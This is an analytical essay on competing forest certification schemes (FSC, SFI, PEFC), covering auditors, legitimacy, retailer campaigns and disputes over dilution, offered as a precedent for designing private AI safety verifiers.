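# Competing Certification Schemes in Forestry and Fisheries as a Precedent for AI Safety Verifiers

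## How private certification works and where rivals can enter

Private certification is a voluntary system in which a non-governmental body writes rules for making a product, independent firms check producers against those rules, and producers that pass may put a label on what they sell. *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009) dates this form of governance to the forestry sector in 1993 and lists fisheries, coffee and ecotourism among the sectors that adopted it later. Environmental groups, retailers and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and associations of timber companies and landowners soon set up competing labels.

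Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) would have a government approve private verifiers, which would then compete for the business of the AI developers they assess. Private certifiers have competed in forestry and fisheries for decades, so people designing AI oversight can learn from their history.

### One plank, from forest to shop

A scheme is the organisation that owns a certification label and the rules behind it. One example is the FSC, whose label might appear on a pine plank in a hardware shop. Its members vote on policy in three chambers (environmental, social and economic) with equal voting power. According to Lawson and Cashore's *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification* (2003), each chamber also splits its votes equally between developed and developing countries, so that no one group dominates. The FSC's ten international principles are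 general, and regional groups turn them into specific rules for their own forests.

*Forest Certification as a Global Civil Society Regulatory Institution* (Meidinger, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of rules that schemes write. Performance rules set a result for the forest, such as conserving its water, soils and biological diversity. Management-system rules require the company to set goals, assign responsibilities, monitor its work and correct its mistakes, but let it choose most of the targets. Many schemes mix the two. The FSC relies mainly on performance rules, while its early North American competitors built on the more flexible management-system approach.

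Once the rules exist, the forest's owner hires an outside auditor, which the schemes call a certification body. The FSC says it does not certify anyone itself. The auditor inspects the forest and, if it meets the rules, issues a certificate that lasts five years, with a further audit every year.

Auditors must also be checked, through a process called accreditation, in which a body above them examines them and licenses them to work. In its early years the FSC both wrote the rules and accredited the auditors. According to *Forest Certification as Environmental Law Making by Global Civil Society* (Meidinger 2003), FSC staff periodically reviewed the auditors' decisions. In 2001 they took away a Dutch auditor's right to issue new certificates, then restored it about a month later after intensive discussions and a training session. The FSC could therefore punish an auditor, but Meidinger thought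 it had very limited resources for this supervision and would probably not get many more.

A log from a certified forest looks like any other log, so every firm that processes or distributes the wood needs its own certificate for chain of custody, the system that tracks certified material from the forest to the finished product. A sawmill without one cannot sell its planks as FSC wood, even if every log came from a certified forest. The tracking rules also allow reclaimed material and wood from "controlled-risk" sources, so a labelled product need not be made entirely of certified timber.

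In this system, the scheme has authority over the auditor, which has authority over the forest owner. Meidinger compares this chain with ordinary government regulation, where an agency sends an inspector to a firm, and points out that in forestry the firm hires and pays the inspector.

The owner hopes to earn the fee back through a higher price or access to customers who insist on the label. The higher price is uncertain. *Green Gatekeepers* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2024), a legal study of environmental certifiers, cites several studies in which consumers are willing to pay more for green products, but also one report that many people who say they would pay more do not.

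A rival certifier's access to the market depends on recognisers, meaning anyone whose acceptance gives a certificate its value. Shoppers are recognisers to some extent, and the FSC reports that 56% of consumers know its label. Large buyers and governments probably matter more. The American retailer Home Depot committed in 1999 to buying FSC-certified wood. The sociologist Bartley argues that retailers adopt rules for their suppliers partly to protect their reputations from activists who shame them in public. Among governments, Meidinger reports that Guatemala requires community forestry groups that receive land concessions in its Biosphere Reserve to obtain FSC certification within three years.

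### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

A customer can see in the shop whether a plank is straight and find out at home whether it warps, but neither inspecting nor using the plank will reveal whether the loggers spared the stream banks. Economists call a quality that the buyer cannot verify even after using the product a credence attribute. Enriques and colleagues hold that environmental qualities tend to be credence attributes.

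This is a problem for honest producers because careful logging usually costs more than careless logging. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, a careless producer can make the same claim and collect the same premium. Buyers who suspect this stop paying extra, and the careful producer then has no commercial reason to stay careful. Enriques and colleagues trace the argument to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, which named certification as one of the institutions that counteract the problem. In forestry certification, a trusted outsider inspects the forest on the buyer's behalf.

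A buyer can see neither the forest nor the audit. McDermott (2011), in *Trust, legitimacy and power in forest certification*, argues that certification is more about trust than certainty, although the root of the word means "to make certain". As Meidinger points out, the label only sorts producers into certified and uncertified, so planks from a forest that barely passed carry the same label as planks from one that far exceeded the rules.

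Enriques and colleagues doubt that lax certifiers of environmental labels reliably lose their reputation and then their customers. People who buy a labelled product get to feel that they have behaved well, which gives them a motive to take the label at face value. They also lose little or nothing personally if the label is false, and the science behind it is often too complex for them to check. Meidinger had made a similar point two decades earlier by comparing certification with financial auditing. Shareholders who lose money on inflated accounts put heavy pressure on accountants, but consumers of certified wood suffer no comparable injury. A certified company's competitors may still have reasons to watch it.

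These arguments are mostly about incentives and do not show how often certificates are wrong. Enriques and colleagues collected data on 456 environmental certifiers in 25 industries and found that many are opaque, often not even disclosing the standards they follow. This is evidence of secrecy more than of error. Their detailed cases cover carbon credits, natural gas, corporate net-zero targets, energy-efficient appliances and animal welfare, none of which is very close to timber. Forestry also has environmental groups that examine the schemes and criticise those they consider weak, providing some of the scrutiny that shoppers cannot.

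### Two markets: schemes and auditors

A forest owner who wants a label must choose a scheme to join and an auditor to hire. Schemes and auditors form separate markets, and competition works differently in each.

Certification schemes compete by offering different rules. An American timber company can seek a label from the FSC or from the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the country's forest and paper trade association created. Other rivals emerged in Canada and Europe. Their standards can differ in stringency, meaning how many issues they cover, how binding the rules are and what level of performance they require. Where schemes publish their rules, critics can at least compare them, and a retailer who dislikes one scheme's rules can refuse its label. A scheme therefore has to satisfy both the companies that will bear the cost of its rules and the recognisers who decide whether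 its label is worth having.

Auditors compete under a single rulebook. A forest owner who has chosen the FSC, for example, then picks one of the firms that the FSC system allows to audit. The owner might choose a firm for its price, its experience, or its reputation for finding few problems. The written rules leave room for such leniency. Meidinger observes that auditors still seem to feel they must exercise a good deal of professional judgment, and that elaborate rules can support more than one conclusion about the same forest, so two auditors could disagree in good faith. The wood carries the same label whichever firm audited the forest, so customers who prefer strict auditors cannot easily favour them.

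Meidinger saw two further problems with how auditors earn their money. The first is what he calls corruption, meaning that self-interest influences an official judgment in a way that conflicts with official duty. Auditors need repeat business, and companies are likely to choose auditors they expect to be sympathetic. The second is funding for enforcement. A government agency can concentrate its inspectors on the firms it suspects most, but an auditor can hardly charge one client extra to watch another more closely. Rivalry also gives auditors a reason not to share what they learn on site, including which rules companies have found ways around.

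Meidinger reasoned from the structure of the system and from experience with other kinds of regulation. He had no rigorous evaluation of forest certification to draw on and did not expect one soon, partly because companies choose whether to join a scheme. That makes it hard to separate the effect of certification from existing differences between companies that seek it and those that don't.

Retailers and governments can discipline a weak scheme by refusing its label, but they are badly placed to discipline a weak auditor within a scheme they accept. That job falls to the accreditor. A strict rulebook therefore doesn't guarantee strict audits, and even a diligent auditor will certify poor forestry if the rulebook allows it. Competition among schemes or auditors doesn't have to lower standards. A large customer who insists on a stricter label gives companies a reason to pay for it, and an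 accreditor who suspends lenient auditors gives the others a reason to be careful.

### How a scheme without state power gains authority

Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) examines why a timber company would obey a private scheme, a form of governance the political scientist calls "non-state market-driven." Levin and colleagues set out an adapted version of his account with five features. First, the state does not use its sovereign power to require compliance. Second, the scheme has procedures that let a wide range of interested parties take part and let the rules adapt over time. Third, the rules address environmental and social problems. Fourth, support comes from producers and consumers along the supply chain, who weigh the costs and benefits of joining. Fifth, someone must verify compliance.

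A government can still take part as a buyer of timber or an owner of forests. But unlike a state forestry law, the scheme cannot fine or imprison anyone, and companies can leave it. Lawson and Cashore argue that its authority comes from the decisions of individual companies, which join in response to both rewards and threats and can change their minds. The Canadian firm J.D. Irving, for example, was one of the first North American forest companies to support the FSC, and obtained certificates for land in New Brunswick and Maine. It later withdrew its commitment in Canada's Maritime provinces, where it felt shut out of drafting the regional standard, but kept it in the north-eastern United States.

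A scheme therefore needs legitimacy, meaning acceptance of its right to set rules. Cashore's account draws on Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which distinguishes three forms of legitimacy by the reason for that acceptance.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. One industry representative told Meidinger that his company would keep its FSC certificate as a matter of simple economic self-preservation, because the FSC and its allies could give the company a bad name in its markets.

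A scheme has moral legitimacy when people judge it to be right, whether or not they gain by it. *Legitimizing Political Consumerism*, a comparison of forest certification in North America and Europe by Cashore, Auld and Newsom, reports that the FSC got this legitimacy from the environmental and social groups at the core of its support. Its less strict rivals also had moral support. Many companies and landowners backed their own associations' schemes out of principle as well as interest, because these schemes left more discretion to the people managing the land.

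A scheme has cognitive legitimacy when people find it so comprehensible and familiar that they take it for granted. In a hypothetical example, sawmill staff would ask for a log's certificate as routinely as its dimensions, without considering whether the practice was profitable or good. Cashore and colleagues left open whether the FSC's pragmatic support would ever become this kind of acceptance.

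Cashore and colleagues also disagreed with Suchman's view that pragmatic legitimacy is the least durable form. They argued that for a company out to maximise profit, self-interest may last longer than moral conviction. But they admitted that a company that supports a scheme only for its market benefits can drop it once certification looks like a burden.

The different forms of support can pull a scheme in opposite directions, which gives rivals a chance to enter. Levin and colleagues summarise a model by Cashore and the political scientist Steven Bernstein in which a new scheme first attracts companies that already meet most of its rules or that activists have publicly shamed. The remaining companies tend to face higher costs, and without a price premium they will not join until the rules become easier. Relaxing the rules lets the scheme grow but risks losing the groups whose approval made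 its label valuable. If the scheme refuses, it may stay small, and industry associations may write a competing standard for the companies it left out, as they did in forestry.

Cashore and colleagues argue that if a rival scheme's rules are too demanding, companies will find the FSC no more burdensome and have little reason to prefer the rival. If the rules are too weak, environmental groups will attack the scheme. In the cases they studied, the FSC's competitors kept revising their rules to win over wholesalers and retailers who bought only FSC wood, and each revision risked losing the loyalty of the landowners and companies the schemes existed to serve.

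## The Forest Stewardship Council

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced no binding convention on forests. In *Our History*, the FSC describes itself as the response of environmentalists, businesses and community leaders to that failure. *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2005) traces the idea further back, to 1988, when the British branch of Friends of the Earth began planning a system to inspect tropical forests and label timber from the well-managed ones. This is an insider's account, because Synnott, a forester, helped to draft the plan and later became the FSC's first executive director.

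In November 1989 Britain put the plan to the International Tropical Timber Organization, whose members are the governments of countries that export or import tropical timber. Malaysia strongly opposed it, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation struck out every mention of certification and labelling. More studies followed, but no decision. Supporters of certification concluded they would have to set it up themselves.

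Forest certifiers were at work before there was a scheme to supervise them. In October 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, a New York environmental group, launched a certification programme and declared state-owned plantations in Java well managed. It used three criteria of its own because no widely accepted standard existed, and Synnott says the decision led to some grief. Certifiers in California were soon drafting separate systems. So when seventeen people met in San Francisco in April 1991 to plan an international body, they had in mind one that would oversee certifiers under a common set of principles.

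Part of the FSC's start-up money came from the Austrian government. In 1992 Austria required labels on imported tropical timber and raised its tariff by 70%. After Indonesia and Malaysia protested under world trade rules, Austria cancelled the increase and made labelling voluntary, and the conservation group WWF persuaded it to give the FSC some of the money it had set aside.

### The founding assembly in Toronto

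The organisers invited 134 people from 24 countries to a founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993. The invitees included environmental and social groups, timber companies, indigenous people and officials from several governments. Some delegates immediately objected to letting anyone with a commercial interest in timber vote. Their objection covered tropical loggers and plantation companies, as well as retailers such as B&Q, a British home-improvement chain whose representative sat on the interim board.

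According to Synnott, the opposition shrank during the meeting. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea found that they did not oppose all logging in tropical forests, and some social groups decided that committed traders deserved a voice. The remaining objectors stayed but abstained from voting.

The delegates also had to decide who would control the new body. The interim board had recommended a foundation without members. Its lawyer had warned that frequent assemblies would be expensive and unwieldy, and the board feared that one interest group might take over an open membership. But the delegates would not approve an organisation in which they had no future say. The board gave way, and a large majority voted for a membership association.

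### How the FSC weights its votes

To prevent a takeover, the founders fixed each group's share of the vote in advance, however many members it had. At first, an economic chamber had 25% of the vote and a combined social and environmental chamber had 75%. Synnott thought these weights arbitrary, and expected members to even them out once they trusted the organisation. Members later did so, giving the social, environmental and economic chambers a third each. This raised industry's share from a quarter to a third, still too little to win a vote on its own.

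Each chamber also splits its votes equally between northern (richer) and southern (poorer) countries, as classified by the United Nations, so there are six groups, each with a sixth of the vote. Suppose the economic chamber has 300 northern companies and 30 southern ones. Both groups have the same total weight, so each southern company's vote counts ten times as much as a northern company's. If another 300 northern companies joined, each northern vote would count half as much and the group's total weight would stay the same.

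These weights apply to elections and to changes to the statutes and principles. Synnott reports that most other important decisions came out of consultations, working groups and lobbying, where no weights are set in advance.

The membership system was hard to run. Disagreements at the first General Assembly in 1996 almost caused what Synnott calls a meltdown. Consultants who were helping to design the Marine Stewardship Council, a similar scheme for fisheries, watched these disagreements and advised against having members. Synnott still thinks membership was worth the trouble, because it gave the FSC the backing of organisations from nearly every side of forestry and made its decisions politically sounder.

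### From global principles to national standards

Early drafts of the FSC's rules read like a forestry manual and grew to 22 pages. Participants at a March 1992 meeting in Washington asked for shorter, more general principles that could apply anywhere. The people who had attended the Toronto assembly approved nine principles in a 1994 ballot, and a tenth, on plantations, followed.

Auditors need something more exact than a principle, so each principle has several criteria, and each criterion has indicators. As a simplified example, a principle might require forest owners to limit environmental damage, and one of its criteria might require them to protect streams. The indicator would give the width of the strip of trees they must leave on each bank, which an auditor can measure.

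The international organisation writes the principles and criteria. In each country, a working group with members from the different interests negotiates the indicators, and the FSC's board must approve them. Sweden had the first approved national standard, in 1996 or 1997. In countries without a national standard, auditors work from interim standards. According to FSC (2018), the organisation has used generic international indicators since 2016 to make national standards more consistent.

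National and regional groups can write very different standards from the same principles, even for similar forests. J.D. Irving left the FSC in Canada's Maritime provinces but stayed in the north-eastern United States, and Lawson and Cashore attribute the difference to the politics of the two regions. In the Maritimes, people had fought for years over spraying pesticide against the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks conifers. Opponents of spraying believed that the government had shut them out, and some of Irving's strongest critics joined the FSC's regional talks. In the American Northeast, environmental groups and landowners had more experience of negotiating together, and the drafters agreed early on how they would make decisions.

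### Putting pressure on retailers

Friends of the Earth had begun pressing timber buyers to change before the FSC existed. Its *Good Wood Guide* of 1987 listed hundreds of British dealers and retailers and classed most of them, including B&Q and Harrods, as contributing to rainforest destruction. In September 1991 B&Q adopted a timber-buying policy that supported certification. It then joined other British companies in a WWF buyers' group, which promised to stop using wood from unverified sources by the end of 1995.

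Synnott visited B&Q's suppliers in early 1992 and found that some managers did not know where their raw materials came from. They were willing to find out but reluctant to make expensive changes for one customer. As more retailers asked the same questions, suppliers came to accept them as reasonable, or at least inevitable.

American campaigners also put pressure on retailers. Rainforest Action Network targeted Home Depot, the world's largest seller of wood, after deciding that the company was too slow to give up wood from old-growth forests. Environmental groups hoped the rest of the industry would follow Home Depot's example, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. In *RAN30*, a history published by the campaign group itself, Herrera counts more than 600 demonstrations at the company's stores and over 250,000 letters, calls, faxes and emails. The investment firm Trillium Asset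 Management co-filed a shareholder resolution to phase out old-growth wood, which won 11% of the vote.

Three months after that vote, on 26 August 1999, Home Depot's chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to give preference to "certified" wood. The pledge, as Herrera quotes it, did not name the FSC. That October, the non-profit Forest Trends (1999) published slides that give the policy as "FSC or equivalent", which left room for other schemes.

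Other companies soon made similar promises, including the housebuilders Centex and Kaufman & Broad and the retailer 84 Lumber (Auld 2012, *Private Regulation In the Forest Sector*). In August 2000, Lowe's, the second-largest American home-improvement chain, went further than Home Depot by promising to prefer FSC certification "over other certification systems" (BuildingGreen, *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies*).

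Activists made it hard for a few large companies to ignore them, and those companies passed the demand for certification on to their suppliers. Ordinary shoppers played little part. Archambault (2006), in *Making the Brand*, cites a survey in which 78.7% of American undergraduates had never heard of forest certification. The FSC was guarded about whether certification brought higher prices. Its 2018 list of the benefits of certification in developing countries, which drew on a 2005 review, included better access to premium timber markets "(where they exist)".

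Archambault argues that the American campaign failed for lack of consumer demand. Home Depot's policy had almost no effect on how many of the country's timber companies sought FSC certification. Home Depot had only about 12% of the American home-improvement market, and it promised to prefer certified wood only "wherever feasible". Archambault wanted campaigners to build consumer demand instead.

The European experience suggests a different remedy, since pressure on retailers worked better there without much help from consumers. British buyers acted as a group and depended on imports. Synnott observed that certification had a high profile from the start in countries that imported or exported a lot of timber, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, and was slower to take hold in more self-sufficient ones, such as France and the United States. Malaysia's minister for primary industries called the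 FSC discriminatory and dishonest in 1992, but told Synnott in 1999 that he welcomed working with it. Synnott heard that Malaysian exporters had told the minister they needed the FSC label to sell abroad, but he was not sure this explained the change.

The supply of certified wood also limited the American promises. In 2001 a WWF ecologist told The Christian Science Monitor (*'Good wood' labeling*) that Home Depot alone could use up the world's certified wood "in about a day". Tim Keating, a campaigner who had helped run the protests, predicted in the same article that certifiers would have to weaken their standards to meet demand. Auld concludes that Home Depot and many of the companies that followed it did not do all they had promised.

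### Growth and the charge of dilution

By then the FSC had loosened one important rule. At first, all the wood in a labelled product had to come from certified forests. In 1995 the manager of a Scottish board factory told Synnott that he could not meet this requirement because his raw material came from hundreds of recycling schemes, thinnings from thousands of properties and waste from countless sawmills. Most of the source forests would not have certificates for years.

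In October 1997 the FSC began to allow mixed products. Up to 75% of the material could be recycled, and up to 30% of the remaining new fibre could come from uncertified forests. A product that used both allowances in full was therefore 17.5% certified fibre (70% of the 25% that was new).

The decision to allow some uncertified wood in labelled products alarmed many people, and some members believed that anything below 100% certified content would ruin the label's credibility. The board replied that its mission was to promote good forestry, and that an unreachable rule would drive away the big manufacturers whose orders could persuade forest owners to improve. The change did not relax the forestry requirements for certified owners. In 2006 the FSC introduced "controlled wood" standards, meant to keep wood from the worst sources out of the uncertified share.

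Moog, Spicer and Böhm criticise the FSC more broadly in their study of its first two decades. They credit it with bringing opposing interests together to write new standards, but argue that it neither transformed commercial forestry nor stemmed tropical deforestation. In their view, market forces and the greater resources of business limit what this kind of organisation can do. Environmental groups then have to choose between staying in a scheme they think ineffective and leaving, which would weaken its legitimacy.

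Whether the FSC abandoned its purpose depends on which founders' aims it is judged by. Synnott recalls that some wanted to stop tropical deforestation and others wanted to favour small community forests, and that the only aim they all shared was good forest management worldwide. Certifying large logging companies did not betray that shared aim, but supporters who had joined for another reason may have seen it as a betrayal.

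The argument about resources is harder to answer, because the FSC's safeguards equalise votes but little else. A timber company can pay staff to attend every working group, while a small charity may struggle to send anyone. Environmental members had a third of the votes in October 2021, when Earthsight and other campaign groups complained in a letter to the FSC's board that industry was drowning those members out and that standards usually became weaker as a result.

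Greenpeace International (2013) had voiced a similar fear eight years earlier. It called the FSC the only credible forest certification system, but thought the FSC had weakened its interpretation of its own standards as it grew. In March 2018 Greenpeace International, a founding member, announced that it would not renew its membership. Its *Statement on Forest Certification and Guidance for Companies and Consumers* (2018) praised the FSC's principles and system of chambers. It objected that the FSC applied the principles unevenly, especially in countries with weak institutions and high corruption, and that the scheme was a tool for extracting timber and did too little to protect forests. It also called for public digital maps of certified forests and the areas that supplied controlled wood.

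The departure was only partial, since Greenpeace offices in Canada, China, New Zealand and the United States remained members. Greenpeace International still called wood with the "FSC 100%" label the best choice when recycled or reclaimed material was unavailable, and it advised buyers to avoid the rival schemes. It warned against the "FSC Mix" label because it had found controlled wood that came from the destruction of forests with high conservation value.

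In response to the complaints, FSC said that the same principles applied everywhere, that auditors visited more often where the risk was higher, and that it did not allow deforestation in certified forests. It answered the charge that it was a tool for forestry by saying that responsible forestry, including harvesting, was its core mandate. It also cited research at Deramakot, a certified forest in Malaysia, where many threatened mammals occupied larger areas and there were more species than at the other sites studied.

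The FSC's reply about its mandate is fair, since it never set out to end logging. Its other answers are weaker. Greenpeace had complained about how the rules worked in practice, and much of the response restated the rules. Deramakot is encouraging, but one well-run forest cannot show what happens in countries where enforcement is poor. The FSC could only answer on maps by pointing to digital tools it was still developing.

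The FSC kept growing at first after Greenpeace left. Its certified area was 10 million hectares in the late 1990s, passed 100 million in 2007 or 2008, and was almost 200 million at the time of Greenpeace's exit. It exceeded 200 million in 2021 but has since fallen to what the FSC now gives as over 150 million. The FSC's account of its history does not explain the drop.

The FSC has also extended its rules. Its Policy for Association, which Greenpeace helped create, allows it to hold companies to account for conduct outside their certified forests. In 2020 it added core labour requirements to its chain-of-custody standards, so sawmills and factories must meet them too. A remedy framework approved in 2022 sets terms on which companies can make amends for past harm. In 2025 the FSC began revising its principles, criteria and indicators, and its members voted on 36 motions at their tenth General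 Assembly.

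## The Sustainable Forestry Initiative and the rise of industry-backed schemes

A year after the Toronto assembly founded the FSC, the American timber industry adopted its own forestry rules. The board of the American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA) approved the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in October 1994, after regional workshops that summer. The AF&PA was the national trade group for forest and paper companies, and its members held about 90% of the country's industrial timberland. They spent 1995 putting the initiative into practice.

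AF&PA's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), a set of slides, gives the scheme two purposes: mainly to improve the health and growth of privately owned American forests, but also "to improve the public policy climate for practicing forestry". By about 2000, nine state legislatures had passed resolutions supporting the SFI. The slides do not name the FSC as a reason for the scheme. *What is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative*, by Weyerhaeuser, one of the large timber companies, presents the scheme as a contribution to the goals of the 1992 Rio summit. In 1995 the SFI was still a code of conduct for a trade association's members, and it began to compete with the FSC's label only as it acquired auditors and its own label.

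### What the association first required

The original SFI document had five principles and 12 guidelines for carrying them out, according to *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative of the American Forest & Paper Association*. Companies had to protect stream banks, improve wildlife habitat, look after "special sites" and contribute to biodiversity. The guidelines expressly allowed the continued use of fertilisers and herbicides. BuildingGreen's *Forest Products Industry Stretches for Sustainability* (1995) called them a significant compromise between the industry's commercial interests and its need for a programme that environmentalists would find credible.

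Many of the SFI's rules required a company to have a policy on a subject but let the company decide its content. In *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, Meidinger (2001) found that the SFI's environmental standards partly imitated the FSC's but were more favourable to industrial forestry. The SFI also did not try to cover social justice, while the FSC had rules on the well-being of workers and local communities.

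The two organisations differed more sharply in who controlled them. Industry had a quarter of the votes in the early FSC, but AF&PA's board, which represented industry alone, decided what the SFI required. Outsiders could advise through an External Review Panel, which reviewed the annual progress report before AF&PA published it. The panel's 18 members came from conservation groups, universities, professional bodies and government.

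Where the FSC required an independent audit, AF&PA asked its members to send in a yearly report on themselves.

AF&PA could punish members, however. In 1996 it made participation in the SFI a condition of membership and expelled 15 companies. Another 10 resigned, citing the SFI as a reason. An expelled company could still sell timber but lost its place in the industry's main lobby. The threat of expulsion let the SFI enrol nearly all of a country's large companies at once, which the FSC never did.

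### Audits, a separate board and a label

According to *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, Sampson's admiring history of the scheme's first seven years, the review panel at first concentrated on whether AF&PA had analysed the companies' figures correctly. Once the figures began to show trends, the panel wanted to know whether the companies' reports were true. From 1999 two foresters, one based at a conservation group and one from the US Forest Service, made more than 50 field reviews over three years. The panel concluded that the progress reports were accurate. Sampson does not say how the foresters chose the sites, so it is hard to know how far their findings apply to other members.

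AF&PA had meanwhile introduced optional audits in November 1998, which a company's own staff, a customer or an independent firm could carry out. Two later industry accounts, Weyerhaeuser's page and *SFI* from FPAC, the Canadian forest industry's association, leave this out and describe the 1998 standard as "backed by third-party audits". In the first year, independent firms certified about 283,000 hectares, or roughly 1% of the land that members had enrolled by January 2000. Sampson expected the certified area to pass 34 million hectares by the end of 2002, out of 45.7 million enrolled.

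Doubts about credibility probably led to the optional audits. Meidinger reports that AF&PA had resisted the FSC's view that outside auditors were essential, arguing that a firm's commitment should be enough. In his account, industry programmes then gave way because they recognised that the public would put limited trust in companies that certified themselves. In *Sustainable Forest Industry*, Virga, an AF&PA director, likewise said that the association would keep improving its verification process to help the programme's credibility. Home Depot's promise came nine months after the original decision, so it cannot explain it. The promise may help to explain why independent audits then spread so quickly, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

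AF&PA next announced a separate board in 2000, and in 2001 the 15-member Sustainable Forestry Board took over the standard and the certification procedures. Conservation and environmental groups, academic and professional experts, and industry leaders each had a third of the seats. Pressure on AF&PA had been building for some time. In May 1999 the Sierra Club issued a press release warning of a "green scam" by AF&PA (listed in the references of Cashore, Auld and Newsom 2003, *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry*). Home Depot made its promise that August, and Lowe's made its own a year later.

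There is direct evidence of what caused this change. Sampson writes that AF&PA moved control to the new board because market research had shown that the association's internal management limited the programme's credibility. Sampson does not say whom the researchers asked, so it is unclear from this account whether retailers, campaigners or the general public mattered most. As a supporter of the SFI, Sampson had little reason to invent a weakness.

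In January 2002 the board completed its legal separation from AF&PA, finishing the same reform, presumably for the same reason. The separation was still partial, because the board controlled only the standard and the certification procedures. TTJ, a timber trade publication, later reported that the board had become the sole governing body for the whole programme, including labelling, marketing and chain of custody. In Packaging Impressions' *Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program Marks Record Growth*, the SFI's Abusow describes the scheme as fully independent, with a board that represents environmental, social and industry interests equally, as the FSC's chambers do.

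AF&PA allowed licensees to use the SFI's marks from 1998 and issued rules for using them in 2000. By 2002, companies could put an SFI label on a product if they had annual surveillance audits. The retailers' promises may explain the label, because they had given sawmills a reason to want a mark that buyers could see, and Home Depot's policy did not require the FSC's mark. This is a plausible guess, since Sampson gives no reason for the label.

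The rules changed over the same years. AF&PA added requirements in November 1999, three months after Home Depot's announcement. The new board, in one of its first actions, told companies to plan for the protection of known sites with critically endangered species and to adopt buying policies that helped eliminate illegal logging. Sampson traces these additions to a public review of the standard. Campaigners had been attacking retailers over wood from endangered forests, which surely influenced the board's choice of subject, although the board may have had other reasons too.

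These changes fit the pattern of revision that Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2004) found among the FSC's competitors in *Governing through markets*. The book compares the United States with British Columbia, Germany, Britain and Sweden, and describes a contest for legitimacy in all five between the FSC and schemes sponsored by industry and landowners. In the United States, the contest brought the FSC and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative closer together. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs*, written for American legislators, found them "very similar in many regards" and noted that both balanced environmental, social and economic interests when negotiating their rules. Determining how much their rules still differ requires measurements.

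### The owners' case for their own schemes

The SFI's defenders argued that certifying only a company's own forests would leave out most of the wood its mills used. By AF&PA's figures, participating companies got only 29% of their raw material from their own land, and most of the rest from loggers, dealers and other private landowners. Sampson counts 10 million individual landowners, who together supplied 59% of US timber. A mill has no legal right to tell these people how to manage their woods.

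The SFI therefore made its members responsible for spreading better methods among their suppliers. Members had to support training for loggers and give landowners information about replanting, wildlife and water protection. Trained loggers delivered 34% of members' wood in 1995 and 94% by 2002. This is an impressive amount of training, but the figure doesn't measure how the loggers worked afterwards.

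Cost was another argument, especially for families with small woodlands. If an auditor charged €2,000 for even the shortest visit, an owner with 20 hectares would pay €100 a hectare, while one with 2,000 hectares might pay little more than €1. The small owner might also cut timber only once in many years but have to pay for an audit every year. A scheme could save such owners a lot of money by certifying them jointly or adapting its paperwork to them.

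Owners also objected to campaigners' control over the FSC. A family with a small wood shared the economic chamber's third of the votes with the sawmills and retailers that bought its timber, and it would bear the cost of new rules that people with no land had voted for. *Seeing the trees for the forest* (Depoorter and Marx, 2022) reports that people in Austria saw the FSC as interfering in the country's forestry. J.D. Irving had made a similar complaint in Canada's Maritime provinces.

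The industry also tended to think the worst forestry was happening elsewhere. Weyerhaeuser writes on its page that certification began with concerns about forest management and illegal logging "primarily in developing countries".

The arguments about cost and control apply to different owners. The companies behind the SFI were large enough to pay for an FSC audit, so they presumably wanted mainly to keep their discretion. Family owners had a stronger case on cost. The FSC has since done more to accommodate them, and by 2025 it had 606 certificates for small and low-intensity forests, 21% more than a year earlier. The owners' complaint about control was reasonable, but so was the suspicion that an industry would be lenient with itself. AF&PA gave up direct control of the SFI's rules after its own market research found that this suspicion was hurting the scheme.

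### How PEFC endorses national schemes

European forest owners' groups acted on these arguments in 1999 by founding the Pan European Forest Certification Council. Many of their members were families with small woodlands, and several countries already had or were drafting national schemes that suited such owners. The council's purpose was to give these schemes a common label. It later took members from other continents and renamed itself the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC).

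PEFC recognizes national schemes through benchmarking, which means judging whole schemes against a common list of requirements. A national body first drafts a forest standard, consults the public and tries to reach consensus among the interested groups, then applies to PEFC. An independent consultant compares the scheme with PEFC's international requirements, which cover both the forestry rules and how the national body wrote them. A panel of experts and PEFC's board review the consultant's report, and PEFC's members make the final decision. If they approve, forests certified under the national scheme count as PEFC-certified.

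PEFC leaves the accreditation of auditors to national accreditation agencies. In 2000 it endorsed its first five schemes, from Finland, Sweden, Norway, Germany and Austria.

The FSC's national groups start from its international principles, whereas PEFC endorses schemes that were developed nationally. Environmental groups argue that this allows weaker safeguards in countries where the forest industry is powerful. PEFC relies on its benchmark to prevent this, and how well that works depends on how demanding the benchmark is and how strictly assessors apply it. According to PEFC's *Annual Review* (2026), the organisation has begun endorsing schemes against a new version of the benchmark.

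PEFC also has international stakeholder members, most of them timber and paper companies or their trade associations, including Weyerhaeuser, Stora Enso and the Indonesian group APRIL. Other members include an international federation of building and wood workers' unions and RECOFTC, which promotes community forestry.

The SFI joined PEFC in 2001 and won its endorsement in 2005, according to *Forest Certification Update 2021* (Fernholz, Bowyer and colleagues, 2021). The SFI operated only in the United States and Canada, and Sampson had complained that an international framework of mutually recognised schemes was "yet to be achieved". PEFC provided one, although the FSC stayed outside it. The endorsement gave foreign buyers and governments that accepted PEFC grounds to accept forests under the SFI too. A South Korean law, for example, recognises PEFC certificates as evidence that imported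 timber is legal.

PEFC's certified area rose from 53 million hectares in 2004 to 220 million in 2010. Fernholz and colleagues say it grew faster than the FSC because it endorsed North American schemes, the largest of which was the SFI. PEFC also endorsed the Canadian Standards Association's scheme in 2005 and the American Tree Farm System, a much older programme for small landowners, in 2008.

### How much forest each scheme covers

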